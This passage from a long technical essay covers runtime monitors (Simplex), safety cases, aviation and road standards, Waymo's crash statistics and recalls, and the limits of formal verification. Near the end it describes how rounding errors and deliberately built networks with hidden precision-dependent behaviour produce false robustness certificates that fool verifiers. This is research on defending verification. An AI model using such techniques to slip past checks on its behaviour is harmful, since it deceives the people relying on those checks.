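The monitor therefore needs to know the recovery set, which contains every state from which the backup can keep the machine within its limits from then on. Suppose the backup brakes at a = 5 m/s². From a speed v, the car stops within a distance of v²/(2a), so the recovery set contains all states in which the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

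d ≥ v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car needs 40 metres. If half a second passes between the sensor's measurement and full braking, the car covers another 10 metres first. With τ for this reaction time, the monitor has to switch before d falls below

vτ + v²/(2a) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

This still assumes that the car holds its speed during the half second. An untrusted network might accelerate instead. At 3 m/s², the car would cover 10.4 metres, reach 21.5 m/s, and then need 46.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch at 56.6 metres, unless it can block the network's command before it takes effect. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general method of shrinking the recovery set by a margin based on how fast the state can change in one time step.

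Few machines have such a simple formula. Engineers can sometimes calculate the recovery set in advance, for instance with a barrier function of the kind used in safety proofs. Otherwise, the monitor can simulate the backup from the current state and check that the machine stays within its limits and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill for a car or a circle at constant height for an aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

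Checking each manoeuvre this way can remove the need to verify the backup in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) let the backup propose a sequence of commands, which the monitor checks before relying on it. If a new sequence fails the check, the machine follows the last one that passed. They proved that this design is safe and used it to prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

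The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the network. In the traditional design, the backup keeps control for good, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019). That is safe, but the machine loses the benefit of the network after a single mistake. Returning control too early can make the machine switch rapidly between the network and the backup. Phan and colleagues return control under stated conditions and retrain the network after its mistakes. They tried this on a rover crossing a field of obstacles and on an artificial pancreas.

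### A system that rescues human pilots

The best evidence that this architecture works in service comes from aircraft where the untrusted controller is the pilot. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

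In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000. The instructor was shouting over the radio for the third time when Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system's designers wanted it first to do no harm, second to avoid interfering with the pilot, and third to prevent collisions. One pilot had told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. In an earlier study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before a collision became unavoidable.

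### A network that learned in flight on an F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System used a neural network to help pilots fly a damaged aircraft. Its conventional part used a model of the aircraft to calculate how to move the control surfaces. When a surface broke, the aircraft no longer responded as the model predicted, and the network learned to correct the difference. Because the network kept learning during the flight, engineers could not assume that the version they tested on the ground would be the one in control later.

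Gupta, Guenther and colleagues therefore developed a tool that estimates, during flight, how uncertain the network's output is. It treats the network's weights as uncertain and calculates the range of outputs they could plausibly produce. NASA flew networks of this kind on a modified F-15, but the tool's results come from a simulator.

In the simulation, the aircraft was flying at 20,000 feet and three quarters of the speed of sound when one of the canards, the small surfaces in front of the wings, failed. The range was narrow before the failure, widened sharply when the pilot next moved the stick and exposed the problem, and narrowed again as the network adapted. In other simulations, the network clearly reduced the jolt from some canard failures but made almost no difference to others. Even after the network had fully adapted, the damaged aircraft responded more slowly and with less damping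 than a healthy one.

A wide range is a useful warning, but a narrow one does not prove that the network is right, because the statistical model behind it may be wrong. The pilot or a backup also has to be able to act on the warning. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that physical damage can change how the plant behaves, so a backup designed for the intact machine may no longer work. A conventional backup would therefore be least reliable after damage, which is what the F-15's network was built to handle.

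### Learned controllers in a fighter jet

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out new flight controllers. Learned controllers first flew it in December 2022, in a programme that DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran with the school (*ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, DARPA, 2023).

The aircraft already had a safety system, proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, that the team had not changed this system while giving the aircraft to "completely unproven robots". He said every test flight had still counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than flying an F-16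 normally. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a related experiment, explains that the limits for experiments are well within what the aircraft can do, so the safety pilot has room to recover.

The programme made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024), and ended with dogfights against an F-16 flown by a person. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

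The 21 flights are a weak test record. Even if they had all used the same controller without a failure, they would rule out only failure rates above about 13%. In fact, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme. But the programme is good evidence for supervision, because the safety system let the team change the software that quickly and still fly with a crew on board.

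Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a live target over eight later flights, in which the AI used data from the aircraft's own sensor. According to DARPA (2026), learned controllers now also fly modified standard F-16s, in which the pilot can take back control with a switch. All these aircraft still rely on a person in the cockpit as the final safeguard. One aim of the work is to let pilots command uncrewed aircraft, which will need a different backup.

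### Attacking the limits on purpose

A safety system for such an aircraft would have to manage without a safety pilot. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a candidate on the X-62A in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, blends the pilot's command with the backup's instead of switching between them:

u = (1 − λ) × u_pilot + λ × u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

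Here h is the smallest safety margin that the aircraft would have if the backup took over now, and β sets how early the system intervenes. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. At the edge of the recovery set, h is 0, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant height.

A human pilot flew the aircraft in place of a network and deliberately tried to break the limits, which is a much more severe test than ordinary flying. In 14 tests over five flights, Guardrails kept the aircraft above a minimum height, below a maximum height and out of a forbidden area. It also capped the commanded g-force at 4 g, but the measured force exceeded that limit by fractions of a g because the model represented the aircraft's response to a command as a simple delay.

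The system also intervened when the aircraft was still fairly far above the minimum height, and when the pilot kept pushing towards a height limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down. Singletary and colleagues could reduce the bobbing by giving the backup more control, but this would leave the pilot with less. Their safety proof applies to a model that treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind.

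*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related safety filter placed over a network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

### What the monitor has to get right

With supervision, engineers have to verify other components instead of the learned controller. According to Sha, they still have to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple component, that the simple component always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault it is supposed to tolerate.

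The recovery set also depends on facts about the world. Suppose the car's monitor switches at 50 metres, but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s². After the half-second delay, the car has 40 metres left and needs 80 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). On a dry road, a sensor that overestimates the distance by 5 metres leads to a crash at about 7 m/s. If the network and the monitor use the same camera, both can miss the same obstacle. Common causes of this kind dominated the risk in Littlewood and Rushby's calculation for two channels.

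The network's own failure rate still matters. If it needs rescuing once every 100 hours and one rescue in 10,000 fails, the machine crashes about once in a million hours. That might be acceptable for some robots but is a thousand times too often for an airliner's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Hobbs and colleagues say a monitor should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not replace it. They also advise against using a monitor if a simple controller could do the whole job.

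### The cost of caution

An engineer worried about wet roads can set the monitor to assume the weaker braking at all times, which raises the switching distance at 20 m/s from 50 to 90 metres. In traffic, other cars would keep moving into the gap and triggering the brakes.

The right gap depends on how quickly the car ahead could stop. If it could stop dead, the car behind needs the full 50 metres. If it can only brake at the same 5 m/s², both cars need 40 metres to stop, and a gap of 10 metres covers the reaction time. A monitor that assumes the car ahead could stop dead would make the car behind nearly useless on a busy road, while one that assumes normal braking gives no guarantee in a pile-up.

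False alarms also add up quickly. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million is a false alarm, the car will brake hard for no reason about once every 28 hours. People will accept more false alarms from some machines than from others. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which can reopen needlessly without much harm but must almost never close on someone.

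### Machines with no safe place to stop

The argument for supervision is strongest when the backup can bring the machine to a state that is always safe. A robot arm in a cage can usually stop, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and an aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs out. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a drone for inspecting mines, where there is no GPS. If the drone loses its signal, it has to retrace its path and land, and a collision on the way could in the worst case cause an explosion.

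A backup controller sometimes has to do more than stop. To pull over from the middle lane of a motorway, it must find a gap, predict what other drivers will do and recognise a safe place to wait. These are among the tasks that led engineers to use a learned controller. The backup may have to do them to be safe, but then it is no longer simple.

Even a slow machine can do harm by stopping. The delivery robot that blocked a wheelchair user at a crossing was standing still, which is what most backup controllers would have made it do.

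### Safety cases

Confidence in a supervised machine depends on several different kinds of evidence, which developers can combine in a safety case. Waymo has published its approach to writing safety cases for its cars, and some AI companies write them for language models.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, divide a case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the writers break it into narrower claims until they can support each one directly. They also look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence. For the braking car, part of the case might look like this.

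| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| At 20 m/s, 50 metres is enough to stop | Calculation | The road slopes downhill |
| The brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² | Track tests | All the tests were on dry roads |
| The sensor measures the distance to obstacles correctly | Statistics from planned trials | The trials did not include fog |
| Full braking begins within half a second | Timing analysis | Another program delays the monitor |
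| The network cannot alter the monitor | Inspection of the hardware and software | A later update connects the two |

The writers must also justify the step from these claims to the conclusion, for example by arguing that the list is complete. This step is often the weakest, because checking each row doesn't reveal a missing claim.

Doubts about separate claims add up. If an assessor has 99% confidence in each of the five claims, the probability that all five are true is at least 95%, however the doubts are related. With 100 claims, each would need 99.95% confidence to give the same minimum. Assessors rarely have such numbers. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating overall confidence as a research topic and expect many judgements to be qualitative.

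A safety case can also become a paper exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was already safe. Searching for defeaters is meant to counter this assumption, and it probably works best when the people searching did not write the case.

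### Aviation and road standards

The standard closest to the Simplex approach is ASTM F3269, which describes how to use a monitor and backup to keep an aircraft with complex software within safe limits. ASTM first issued it for drones in 2017 and widened it to other aircraft in 2021. It gives developers a recognised method, but to use it for certification, they still have to persuade the aviation authority that it suits their aircraft.

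The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has concentrated on the learned component itself. Its 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It also excludes reinforcement learning and networks that keep learning in use, so it would cover neither a controller trained by trial and error nor the F-15's network. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and opened them for consultation. The aviation standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working together on a process for developing learned components (ARP6983/ED-324), which was still a draft in mid-2025.

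UL 4600, a standard for driverless cars, requires a safety case and lists topics the case must cover, but sets no maximum crash rate. The standards organisation UL published it in 2020 and issued a third edition in 2023. It is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it. The United Nations' 2025 draft of its general regulation on automated driving also requires a safety case, along with an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety.

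An older UN rule, Regulation 157, allows cars to drive themselves in a motorway lane, and since 2023 they can do so at up to 130 km/h. The car must alert the driver to take over when it reaches the limits of what it can handle. If the driver does not respond, the car slows down, turns on its hazard lights and normally stops in its lane. The regulation calls this a "minimum risk manoeuvre", since a stationary car on a motorway is still in some danger.

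## Does a good record carry over to new software and new conditions?

The third X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space in the 1960s, had a self-adjusting flight controller, Honeywell's MH-96. It used rules written by engineers, not a neural network, and adjusted only its gains, which set how strongly the control surfaces respond to an error in the aircraft's motion.

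The right gain depends on how dense the air is. A tail surface that pushes hard at low altitude does almost nothing where the air is thin, so the controller needs a high gain near the top of the flight and a low one on the way down. If the gain is too high, each correction overshoots and the aircraft oscillates. The MH-96 used this effect to set its gains. It raised each gain until a small, steady oscillation appeared in the control loop, then lowered the gain if the oscillation grew and raised it if the oscillation faded.

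The aircraft had flown 64 times with this system before its flight on 15 November 1967. During the climb that day, an electrical disturbance affected the controls. Near the top, the pilot, Michael Adams, let the nose drift sideways, probably after misreading an instrument. The aircraft went into a spin at about 230,000 feet and five times the speed of sound, and came out of it at about 118,000 feet, upside down and diving. The MH-96 then began a large oscillation, which stopped it from lowering the pitch gain as the air thickened. The aircraft broke up near 65,000 feet, where the air is more than twelve times as dense as at 118,000 feet, and Adams died.

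One loss in 65 flights doesn't contradict the earlier record, since 64 clean flights only put the failure rate below about 4.6%. But none of those 64 flights included recovery from a spin at that speed, so they provided hardly any evidence about how the controller would handle one.

People who rely on a record treat it as evidence about the controller, while critics say it is evidence about only one version in one set of conditions. The X-15 case supports the critics' point about conditions, but it doesn't test their point about versions because the controller followed the same rules throughout. Driverless cars are a better test because their makers keep changing the software and adding new cities and roads.

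### How a change affects the failure rate

A controller's failure rate is an average over the situations it meets:

p = Σ wₛfₛ

where wₛ is the share of runs that involve situation s, and fₛ is the failure rate in that situation. A plain count of failures estimates only the total, p. New conditions change the shares, which statisticians call distribution shift, while new software changes the failure rates.

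Suppose a car fails on 1 in 1,000 rainy trips and 1 in 100,000 dry ones. The car fails about once in 17,000 trips in a city where 5% of trips are rainy, and about once in 2,500 in a city where 40% are.

Under this kind of shift, if no situation becomes more than r times as common as before, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of r, because no term in the sum can grow by more than that. Here rain becomes eight times as common, and the failure rate rises by a factor of 6.8. An engineer who knows the old failure rate and the weather in both cities can therefore calculate an upper bound for the new city before any trips there, as long as rain in one city is much like rain in the other.

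No such bound exists for a situation missing from the old record, such as the moved coin in CoinRun. New software also removes the bound, because it could change every fₛ at once.

### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo has the most useful record for testing these ideas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes on ordinary streets with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

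| Crashes involving | Waymo cars | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |

Chance can't explain gaps this large. Even for the rarest category, with three crashes, the 95% upper limit on the underlying average is about nine, which would still be 85% below the human figure. Waymo adjusts the human rates for where in each city its cars drive most, but not for the time of day.

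The company collected these figures about its own product, but it has to report the crashes to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, and outsiders have checked a similar comparison. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo cars had 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Companies also file reports on much smaller bumps, so the researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported.

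The results differed between cities, with reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than human drivers', but the sample was too small to show a clear difference. Waymo's later figures for Austin, over 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes. The insurers' study also ended before Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in late 2025, so it offers almost no evidence about freeway driving.

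Empty cars complicate comparisons of injuries. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes in the federal reports involved a car with no passenger. Among crashes above a minimum severity, someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human-driven crashes. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the driverless figure to 44%, which removed about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anybody is inside, and that crashes with airbags fell by about as much as crashes with injuries. This good reply suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of the difference in crash rates.

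### Too few miles to compare deaths

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate RAND used, human driving would lead to about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. The probability of no deaths would be e^(−2.96), or 5.2%. A record with no deaths would therefore have fallen just short of the usual 95% standard, though a few million more miles without a death would have reached it.

At least two people have died in crashes that involved driverless Waymo cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo that had stopped for a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck the rider.

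Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers the mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. Its serious-injury category, which includes deaths, contains about three crashes, so at most about three were fatal, excluding any crashes for which Waymo could not get a police report.

Two deaths over this distance are compatible with a true rate from about 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, or from a twelfth of the human rate to almost two and a half times it. Leaving out these deaths because the Waymo cars were not at fault would make the comparison unfair, since the human figure includes deaths in which the other driver was to blame. The national rate is also a crude standard, because it covers rural roads and freeways as well as city streets.

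Serious injuries provide some indirect evidence about deaths. A car that causes far fewer serious injuries will probably cause fewer deaths too, unless it has some rare fault that is usually fatal. Such a fault could easily go unseen in 271 million miles of driving.

### One total for many versions and cities

The 271.3 million miles combine every software release since the service began. Waymo argues that dividing the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics, and points out that studies of automatic braking pool several manufacturers' systems. Pooling is a sensible way to find out whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but most of the miles are only indirectly relevant to whether the latest release is safe.

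Insurers face this problem whenever they set a price for the coming year. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats each software release as a sudden change in risk. From June 2025 to April 2026, Waymo cars reported 648 crashes of any severity over about 116 million miles in four cities. The rate was 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix, about 7 in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and 10.2 in Austin. Waymo changed how its cars respond to school buses during this period, but the crash reports name only three software versions, so analysts can't use them to separate the releases.

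Jang then estimated the crash rate in three cities before the cars had any record there, borrowing most from existing cities with similar streets.

| City | Most similar existing city | Middle estimate, crashes per million miles | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | Austin | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |

The top of Miami's range is about 250 times the bottom. All three middle estimates are also well below the rate in every existing city, which is a reason to doubt the model's details. Local experience changes the estimates quickly, though. After a million miles in Miami, the middle estimate would fall to 0.30 with no crashes or rise to 2.13 with three.

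### Closed freeway lanes

A controller with a good overall record can still have a serious fault in one situation, as Waymo's did on freeways. In April 2026, several Waymo cars drove into freeway areas closed for construction. The company stopped driverless freeway trips in May and recalled 3,871 cars in June, after at least 13 such cases, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports. According to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

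Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Its cars later returned to the freeways, where the problem recurred. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

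California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the operation "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then suspended driverless freeway trips in every market, for the second time that year. It also recalled all 4,488 of its cars, and at the end of November it still had no permanent fix.

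None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so a count of crashes would not have included them. The only warning came from near misses, not from the good record on city streets. There were 13 incidents before the June update and 11 in the autumn, but these counts can't show whether the update helped without the number of freeway miles driven in each period.

Another update may also have failed. In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that could let a car stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's lights were flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that every affected car had already received the new software. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA began to investigate in November 2026 whether that update had failed, because most of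 the known violations came after it.

Weather, like a new type of road, can expose a gap. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* traces a recall to an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. None of Waymo's current cities gets much snow, so its record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow either.

### How much old evidence is worth after a change

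An assessor doesn't have to choose between accepting an old record in full and throwing it away. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, use conservative Bayesian inference to give it partial weight. Their car keeps the same software but goes from winter driving to summer driving. The assessor has to justify three beliefs beforehand:

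- 80% confidence that the failure rate in winter is at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios, where a scenario is a short sequence of events in traffic
- 80% confidence that the rate in summer is at most 1 in 10,000
- 90% confidence that the rate in summer is no higher than in winter

The third belief connects the two records. Data on weather and traffic can support it, for example by showing that difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

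In an example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, an assessor wants to show that a car's summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and the car has completed 200 summer scenarios without a failure. They calculate that worst-case confidence in this claim is 84.4% with no winter record, rises to 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios, and then levels off. Those 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

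A simpler case shows where a ceiling like this comes from. Suppose that the assessor's 80% confidence is that the car never fails at all. In the worst case, there is a 10% chance that it never fails in winter but fails slightly more than once in 1,000 scenarios in summer. That leaves 70% for a car that never fails in either season. An endless clean winter rules out every other possibility but can't separate these two. The 200 clean summer scenarios reduce the weight of the bad one from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.999²⁰⁰, or 0.082, so the ceiling is

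0.7 / (0.7 + 0.082) ≈ 89.5%

Only more summer driving, or a stronger argument that summer is no worse, can raise it.

However, the published figures seem too high given that the stated beliefs allow even a good car to fail once in 10,000 scenarios. The following starting beliefs meet all three conditions.

| Probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
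| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | just over 1 in 1,000 | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | zero | just over 1 in 1,000 |

After 1,000 clean winter scenarios and 200 clean summer ones, Bayes' theorem gives 84.7% confidence in the summer claim, so 89.9% can't be the worst case. With 10,000 clean winter scenarios, confidence falls to about 75%. This is because a long run of clean winter scenarios is more likely with a car that never fails in winter than with one that fails once in 10,000 scenarios, and under these beliefs the car that never fails in winter is unsafe in summer. Confidence therefore levels off only if the assessor has grounds to think that the car may be free of faults, which is hard to argue for a large network.

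Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Earlier papers, including a 2020 paper by Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao, apply similar reasoning to a replacement program thought to be better than the old one. The mathematics carries over easily, but the third belief is harder to justify. An assessor can compare two seasons by counting rainy days, but no similar count shows that a retrained network is at least as safe as the old one.

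### Approving each release

Waymo assesses every release before it goes into service. Its staff examine each candidate's vehicle design, driving behaviour and operations against acceptance criteria, and a safety case sets out why the process is adequate. The company later checks that process against data from the road. A long run of good releases is therefore evidence for the company's way of making and approving them, which gives some reason to trust the next one.

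Earlier releases are evidence about a new one only if the new one resembles them, as in Littlewood and Strigini's example of a company's earlier products. The incidents continued after the construction-zone update passed approval, so an assessor should have less confidence in the approval process when an update is meant to fix a rare situation.

Waymo can detect some bad releases from their results on the road. Jang's mileage figures imply about 2.4 million miles a week, so a release that stays in service for six weeks covers about 15 million miles and should be involved in about ten injury crashes at Waymo's present rate. If the company investigated whenever there were 16 or more, a release no worse than the others would cause a false alarm about 5% of the time, and one that doubled the injury rate would be caught about 84% of the time. But a release that doubled the rate of serious injuries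 would raise the expected number in six weeks only from 0.17 to 0.33, which is too small a change to detect.

### Changes that leave a record usable

| Change | What remains of the old record |
|---|---|
| Familiar situations in different proportions, same software | All of it, after adjusting for the new proportions |
| A new situation, same software | The evidence about the other situations |
| An update that leaves nearly all decisions the same | Most of it, with an allowance for the runs that differ |
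| A retrained network | Evidence about the development process, and about any monitor that stays the same |
| Withdrawal from one type of road | The evidence about the remaining roads |

Engineers can work out the allowance for a small update. If two versions behave identically throughout a run, either both fail or neither does. Hence

p_new ≤ p_old + d

where d is the share of runs in which they behave differently. To estimate d, engineers can feed recorded sensor data to the new version and compare its commands with those the old version gave. As long as the commands match, the car would have been in the same place and received the same data, so the recording remains valid without a simulator. If 30,000 recorded trips show no difference, d is below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

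This works well for a handwritten rule about school buses, which has no effect on most trips, but badly for a retrained network, because retraining slightly changes almost every command. Engineers would then need a simulator or a new road test to show that the small changes stay harmless as the closed loop repeats them.

A car has almost no record in a new situation, however many miles it has driven elsewhere. Deploying it in stages limits the harm while that record grows. California wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to the state's freeways without drivers. For now, the company is testing on them with trained staff behind the wheel.

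## Does the simulator or mathematical model match the real machine?

Testing every new version on the real machine takes a long time, and some situations are too dangerous to stage. Engineers therefore do much of their testing and analysis on a model of the machine, but a simulated test or a closed-loop proof is only as reliable as that model.

A correct proof about the pendulum can mislead if the model uses the wrong weight. Under the handwritten rule T = −k₁θ − k₂θ̇, the pendulum settles upright if k₂ is positive and k₁ is greater than mgL. On Earth, with a weight of 0.5 kg and a rod of 0.5 metres, mgL is 2.45, so an engineer who sets k₁ to 2.7 can prove that the pendulum settles upright from any small lean. But if the real weight is 0.6 kg, mgL is 2.94, and the pendulum tips over until it rests about 40 degrees from upright. Running more simulations with a 0.5 kg weight would not reveal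 the mistake.

The X-62A slightly exceeded the g-force limit set by Guardrails because the system's model was too simple. But DeepMind's tokamak controller went straight from a simulator to a real plasma, so an imperfect model can be good enough.

### The critics of proof

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers used a verification tool to show that the software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021 would not fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce a 50% failure rate only to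 about 40%.

Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with the same wiring and no manufacturing defects. Checking would require continual physical inspection.

Chip design ought to be the easiest case for proof, because a digital circuit is built to behave like a system of symbols. Even there, engineers generally prove only small parts correct and test the whole design with random simulations. One proof that a chip's division circuit was correct took seven and a half hours of computing. Defenders of proof reply that this computing only has to be done once, and that engineers can combine proofs of small parts into proofs of larger ones.

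Dickson's argument is strongest where nobody has a usable model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, researchers would have to predict its effects on a human body over years, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The argument is weaker for a machine with a few measurable properties. One reader also objected that the proposals Dickson criticises included much narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a milder position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supporting formal verification but complaining that many papers claim too much for it.

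### When the computer rounds its numbers

A model can also differ from the machine in its arithmetic. Most verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round the result of almost every step. In single precision, a common number format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 comes to 0, because the format cannot store 16,777,217. If the computer subtracts before adding, the answer is 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find counterexamples to verified claims about image classifiers. The verifier had to prove that no change to an image within a set limit would alter the network's answer. Jia and Rinard darkened an image until the verifier could only just prove this, and used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer. They then made tiny random adjustments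 to the changed image until rounding errors changed the network's answer, producing an image that the verifier had ruled out.

For ordinary networks, the practical danger seems small. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a formally verified program that certifies image classifiers. On three normally trained networks, false certificates appeared only for changes of at most about two millionths, far below the usual limits of 0.14 to 0.3. A search of the certified test images found no counterexample at those limits.

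The danger is greater if the network comes from someone untrustworthy. Murray added huge numbers to one network's internal values and subtracted them again at the output, which changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic but greatly magnifies the rounding errors. The network was still 98.33% accurate, and the program certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. Murray's own certifier includes a bound on the rounding error in its calculation, and it rejected every certificate the search had refuted.

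Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only on computers that calculate with a particular precision or order of operations. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. A proof should therefore cover the network as it runs on the machine's own processor.

### Proving the property for every plant within bounds

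Control engineers have a standard way to handle uncertainty about a model, which is to include the uncertainty in the model. If the pendulum's weight could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 kg, the engineer can choose a k₁ above 2.94, which works for the whole range. *Robust Stability of Neural Feedback Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* (2025) gives conditions for proving this kind of result when the controller is a neural network, and uses an inverted pendulum as one of its examples.

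The safety margin must also cover the controller's own errors. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) describes a robot that can only move towards a wall. In each control cycle, which lasts at most T, the robot picks a speed v such that p − Tv ≥ 0, where p is its distance from the wall. In exact arithmetic the robot never hits the wall, but it may come to rest touching it, and then the slightest error in v causes a collision. Braking earlier does not help, because small errors could still move the robot closer in every cycle. The solution is to let the robot reverse and to require p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0, where δ is the largest possible error in its speed.

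Teuber and colleagues found the same weakness in a cruise-control rule that earlier researchers had proved safe. The rule relied on the car braking at exactly full strength. They revised the rule and proved that a network following it is safe for every rounding or braking error up to a stated limit. Verification took about nine minutes, compared with two when they ignored errors.

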